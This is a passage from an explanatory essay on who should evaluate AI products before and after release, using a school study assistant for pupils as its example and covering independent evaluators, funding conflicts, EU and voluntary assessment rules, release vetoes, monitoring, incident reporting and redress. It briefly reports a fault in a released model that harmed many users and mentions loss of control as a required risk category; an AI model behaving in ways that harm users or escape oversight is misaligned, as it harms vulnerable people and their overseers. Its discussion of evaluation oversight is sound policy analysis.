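Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation work by who is best placed to do it. Companies that build models should lead capability tests, because they have the deepest access to the model and can change it. Companies that turn a model into a product should lead evaluations of human interaction, since they know the intended users and control the features. Governments and other public bodies are best placed to assess systemic impact, which extends beyond any one company's customers. Each group should still contribute to the evaluations that others lead.

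For the study assistant, this division leaves gaps. The developer has the conversation logs and, unlike the school, can retrain the model, but it needs the school to tell it the counsellor's hours. A public education authority could compare attendance at counselling across hundreds of schools, but only if the schools record it in the same way and somebody tells the authority which of them use the assistant. Someone has to be responsible for combining this information, and the contract between the school and the developer is a sensible place to say who.

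Dividing the labour doesn't remove conflicts of interest. A developer that has promised investors a September launch will find it hard to treat an ambiguous result in August as a reason to wait. Independent evaluators have less to gain from a launch, and they can run the same tests on competing products and publish results that a company might prefer to leave out.

In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models from several companies, and looked for 14 kinds of behaviour relevant to mental health. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. This matters for a study assistant because a pupil might first mention suicidal thoughts in a short story for English homework.

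Transluce depended on the companies to make parts of its study realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic shared anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for support, and they and Google DeepMind gave the lab special access to study how their chatbot apps differ from the programming interfaces that most evaluators test. Outsiders who test only the programming interface may be evaluating a product that few pupils see. But companies can withdraw this access, which gives evaluators a reason to be gentle. The models in the study had also already been released, and an independent evaluation can influence a launch only if the evaluators get access beforehand. Public tools such as *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* somewhat reduce the dependence on companies, because anyone can inspect their criteria and transcripts.

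Funding raises a similar problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI products that children and teenagers use, gets some of its money from the AI industry. This doesn't make its findings wrong, and without that money it might be too small to test many products. But the funder's incentives matter, as other industries show. In the United States, car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars, and the insurers save money when cars are safer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and the banks wanted high ratings. AI developers are more like the banks than the insurers, because they benefit when their own products are rated well.

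The institute's independence therefore depends on the terms of its funding. A funder should have no say in which products the institute tests, or in whether and when it publishes. Getting several years' money in advance would also help, because a company couldn't cut it off after a bad result. A school reading one of the institute's ratings should check these terms and whether the product's maker is a donor.

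### Legal duties and voluntary methods

As of December 2026, four instruments are especially relevant to evaluation before release. The EU's rules bind the organisations they cover, but companies choose whether to sign the code. The other two are voluntary.

| Instrument | Who uses it | What it requires or recommends beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, EU AI Act | Mainly public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI, from 2 December 2027 | An account of the use, the people affected, the risks, human oversight and the response if harm occurs |
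| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies that sign it, for the most advanced general-purpose models | An assessment of harmful manipulation and other large-scale risks, and a report to the EU's AI Office |
| HUDERIA, Council of Europe | Governments and companies that choose to | A study of the context, consultation, an assessment of effects on rights and democracy, and a plan to reduce harm |
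| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | A documented assessment of effects on individuals, groups and society |

**The fundamental rights impact assessment** is the duty of the organisation that uses the system, here the school rather than the developer. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone the rules for this kind of high-risk system. The school would have to complete the assessment before first use and notify a public authority of the results, but it would not need the authority's approval.

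If the school were in the EU, whether the duty applied would depend on the assistant's purpose, which has little to do with the most serious risks. The Act treats AI in education as high-risk if, for example, it is meant to evaluate what pupils have learned, including when the results steer their learning. An assistant that quizzes pupils and adapts to their scores could count as high-risk, but one that only explains algebra probably wouldn't, even if pupils regularly told it about self-harm.

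The Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, which the AI Office has had powers to enforce since August 2026. Signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must define in advance what level of risk they would accept, normally bring in independent evaluators, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The harmful manipulation category covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it excludes one lonely pupil's dependence. Signatories must separately consider other large-scale risks, including risks to public health.

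The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted **HUDERIA** in 2024. Its users weigh how serious an effect would be, how many people it would reach, how likely it is and whether anyone could reverse it. They should also consult the people affected, which would bring pupils and parents into the school's decision.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, recommends that an organisation decide when to carry out an assessment, who is responsible for it, which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review, and which should be off limits. It also covers approving the results and later monitoring. An organisation can follow all of this and still choose a lenient threshold.

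Between them, the four would give the school a good list of questions. None of them contains a number for missed alerts.

### Evaluation as cover

Critics object that evaluation can make a decision look respectable after someone has already made it. The school might have signed the contract in March and told parents in May. If the developer delivers a 60-page assessment in August, hardly anyone will expect it to change the plan, but the head teacher can point to it if something goes wrong. A long report may even make parents less watchful.

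The AI Act would allow a school to describe the risk of missed alerts accurately, notify the authority and open the assistant the next morning. OpenAI released both GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 after test results or testers' reports had given cause for concern. It gave its reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, which allows others to challenge them, but OpenAI both wanted to release the model and judged whether those reasons were good enough.

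Weidinger and colleagues reply that evaluation must have real consequences. Results must be able to delay or stop a release, which good intentions alone can't ensure. At the school, the counsellor could hold a veto if the miss rate exceeded the agreed limit. The governors could overrule her only in writing and would have to send their reasons to parents. The contract could let the school postpone the start without penalty, since the veto would rarely be used if it cost the school £50,000.

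Outsiders can check whether evaluators have real power over releases by asking what evaluation has changed. If a developer has run 200 release reviews and never delayed a release, its reviews probably come too late or its thresholds are too low, although its products may be excellent.

Letting a test block a release gives people more reason to make the test easy, which is another reason to give it to a separate team. A delay can also leave pupils with a worse chatbot in the meantime. An evaluation without a veto can still be useful if the developer publishes it, because a school can then decline to buy the product, or a court can later establish what the company knew. The objection to evaluations without a veto is therefore right about private ones that nobody can act on, but weaker against published ones.

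### Monitoring, incidents and redress

OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-4o within days of launch by watching early usage and feedback. This worked because the fault was visible in individual replies and affected a huge number of people at once. That kind of monitoring would take much longer to reveal that a few pupils in each school had stopped confiding in their friends.

The school therefore needs to keep monitoring what worried it before release, such as who pupils confide in, and to set a threshold for acting on what it finds. It might agree that if there are two missed disclosures in a term, the assistant will be unavailable after ten at night until the developer has explained both. Without such a rule, each incident can seem too small to justify the trouble of switching anything off.

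OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that no launch is small, and that includes updates. A school can't look for changes it doesn't know about, so the developer should tell the school before it changes the model or the alert rule, and rerun the tests that the original decision relied on. The developer should also keep the previous version ready, since OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o only because it still had that version.

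An incident report records a harm so that others can avoid repeating it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must report serious incidents involving their most advanced models to the authorities within 10 days of learning of a possible link to a death, or 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Near misses are more common and can be just as informative. American pilots have reported theirs confidentially since 1976 to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. A shared scheme for schools could collect cases in which the assistant sent no alert but a friend told a teacher the next morning. A school that saw one such case in a year might think it was a fluke, but reports from 500 schools could reveal a pattern within a month.

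Redress is for people the assistant has already harmed. A pupil whose short story triggered a false alert should be able to have the alert removed from her record and complain to a named person who must answer within a few days. Parents may want compensation for more serious harm. Lawsuits such as the Raine family's against OpenAI can provide that, but they take years.

Complaint systems usually start from the user's account, which leaves out some of the people an assistant can harm. If a pupil can no longer get an appointment with the counsellor because of an assistant she has never used, she has no conversation to report. She may not know that the assistant is the reason, so the school has to give her a way to complain about not getting an appointment.
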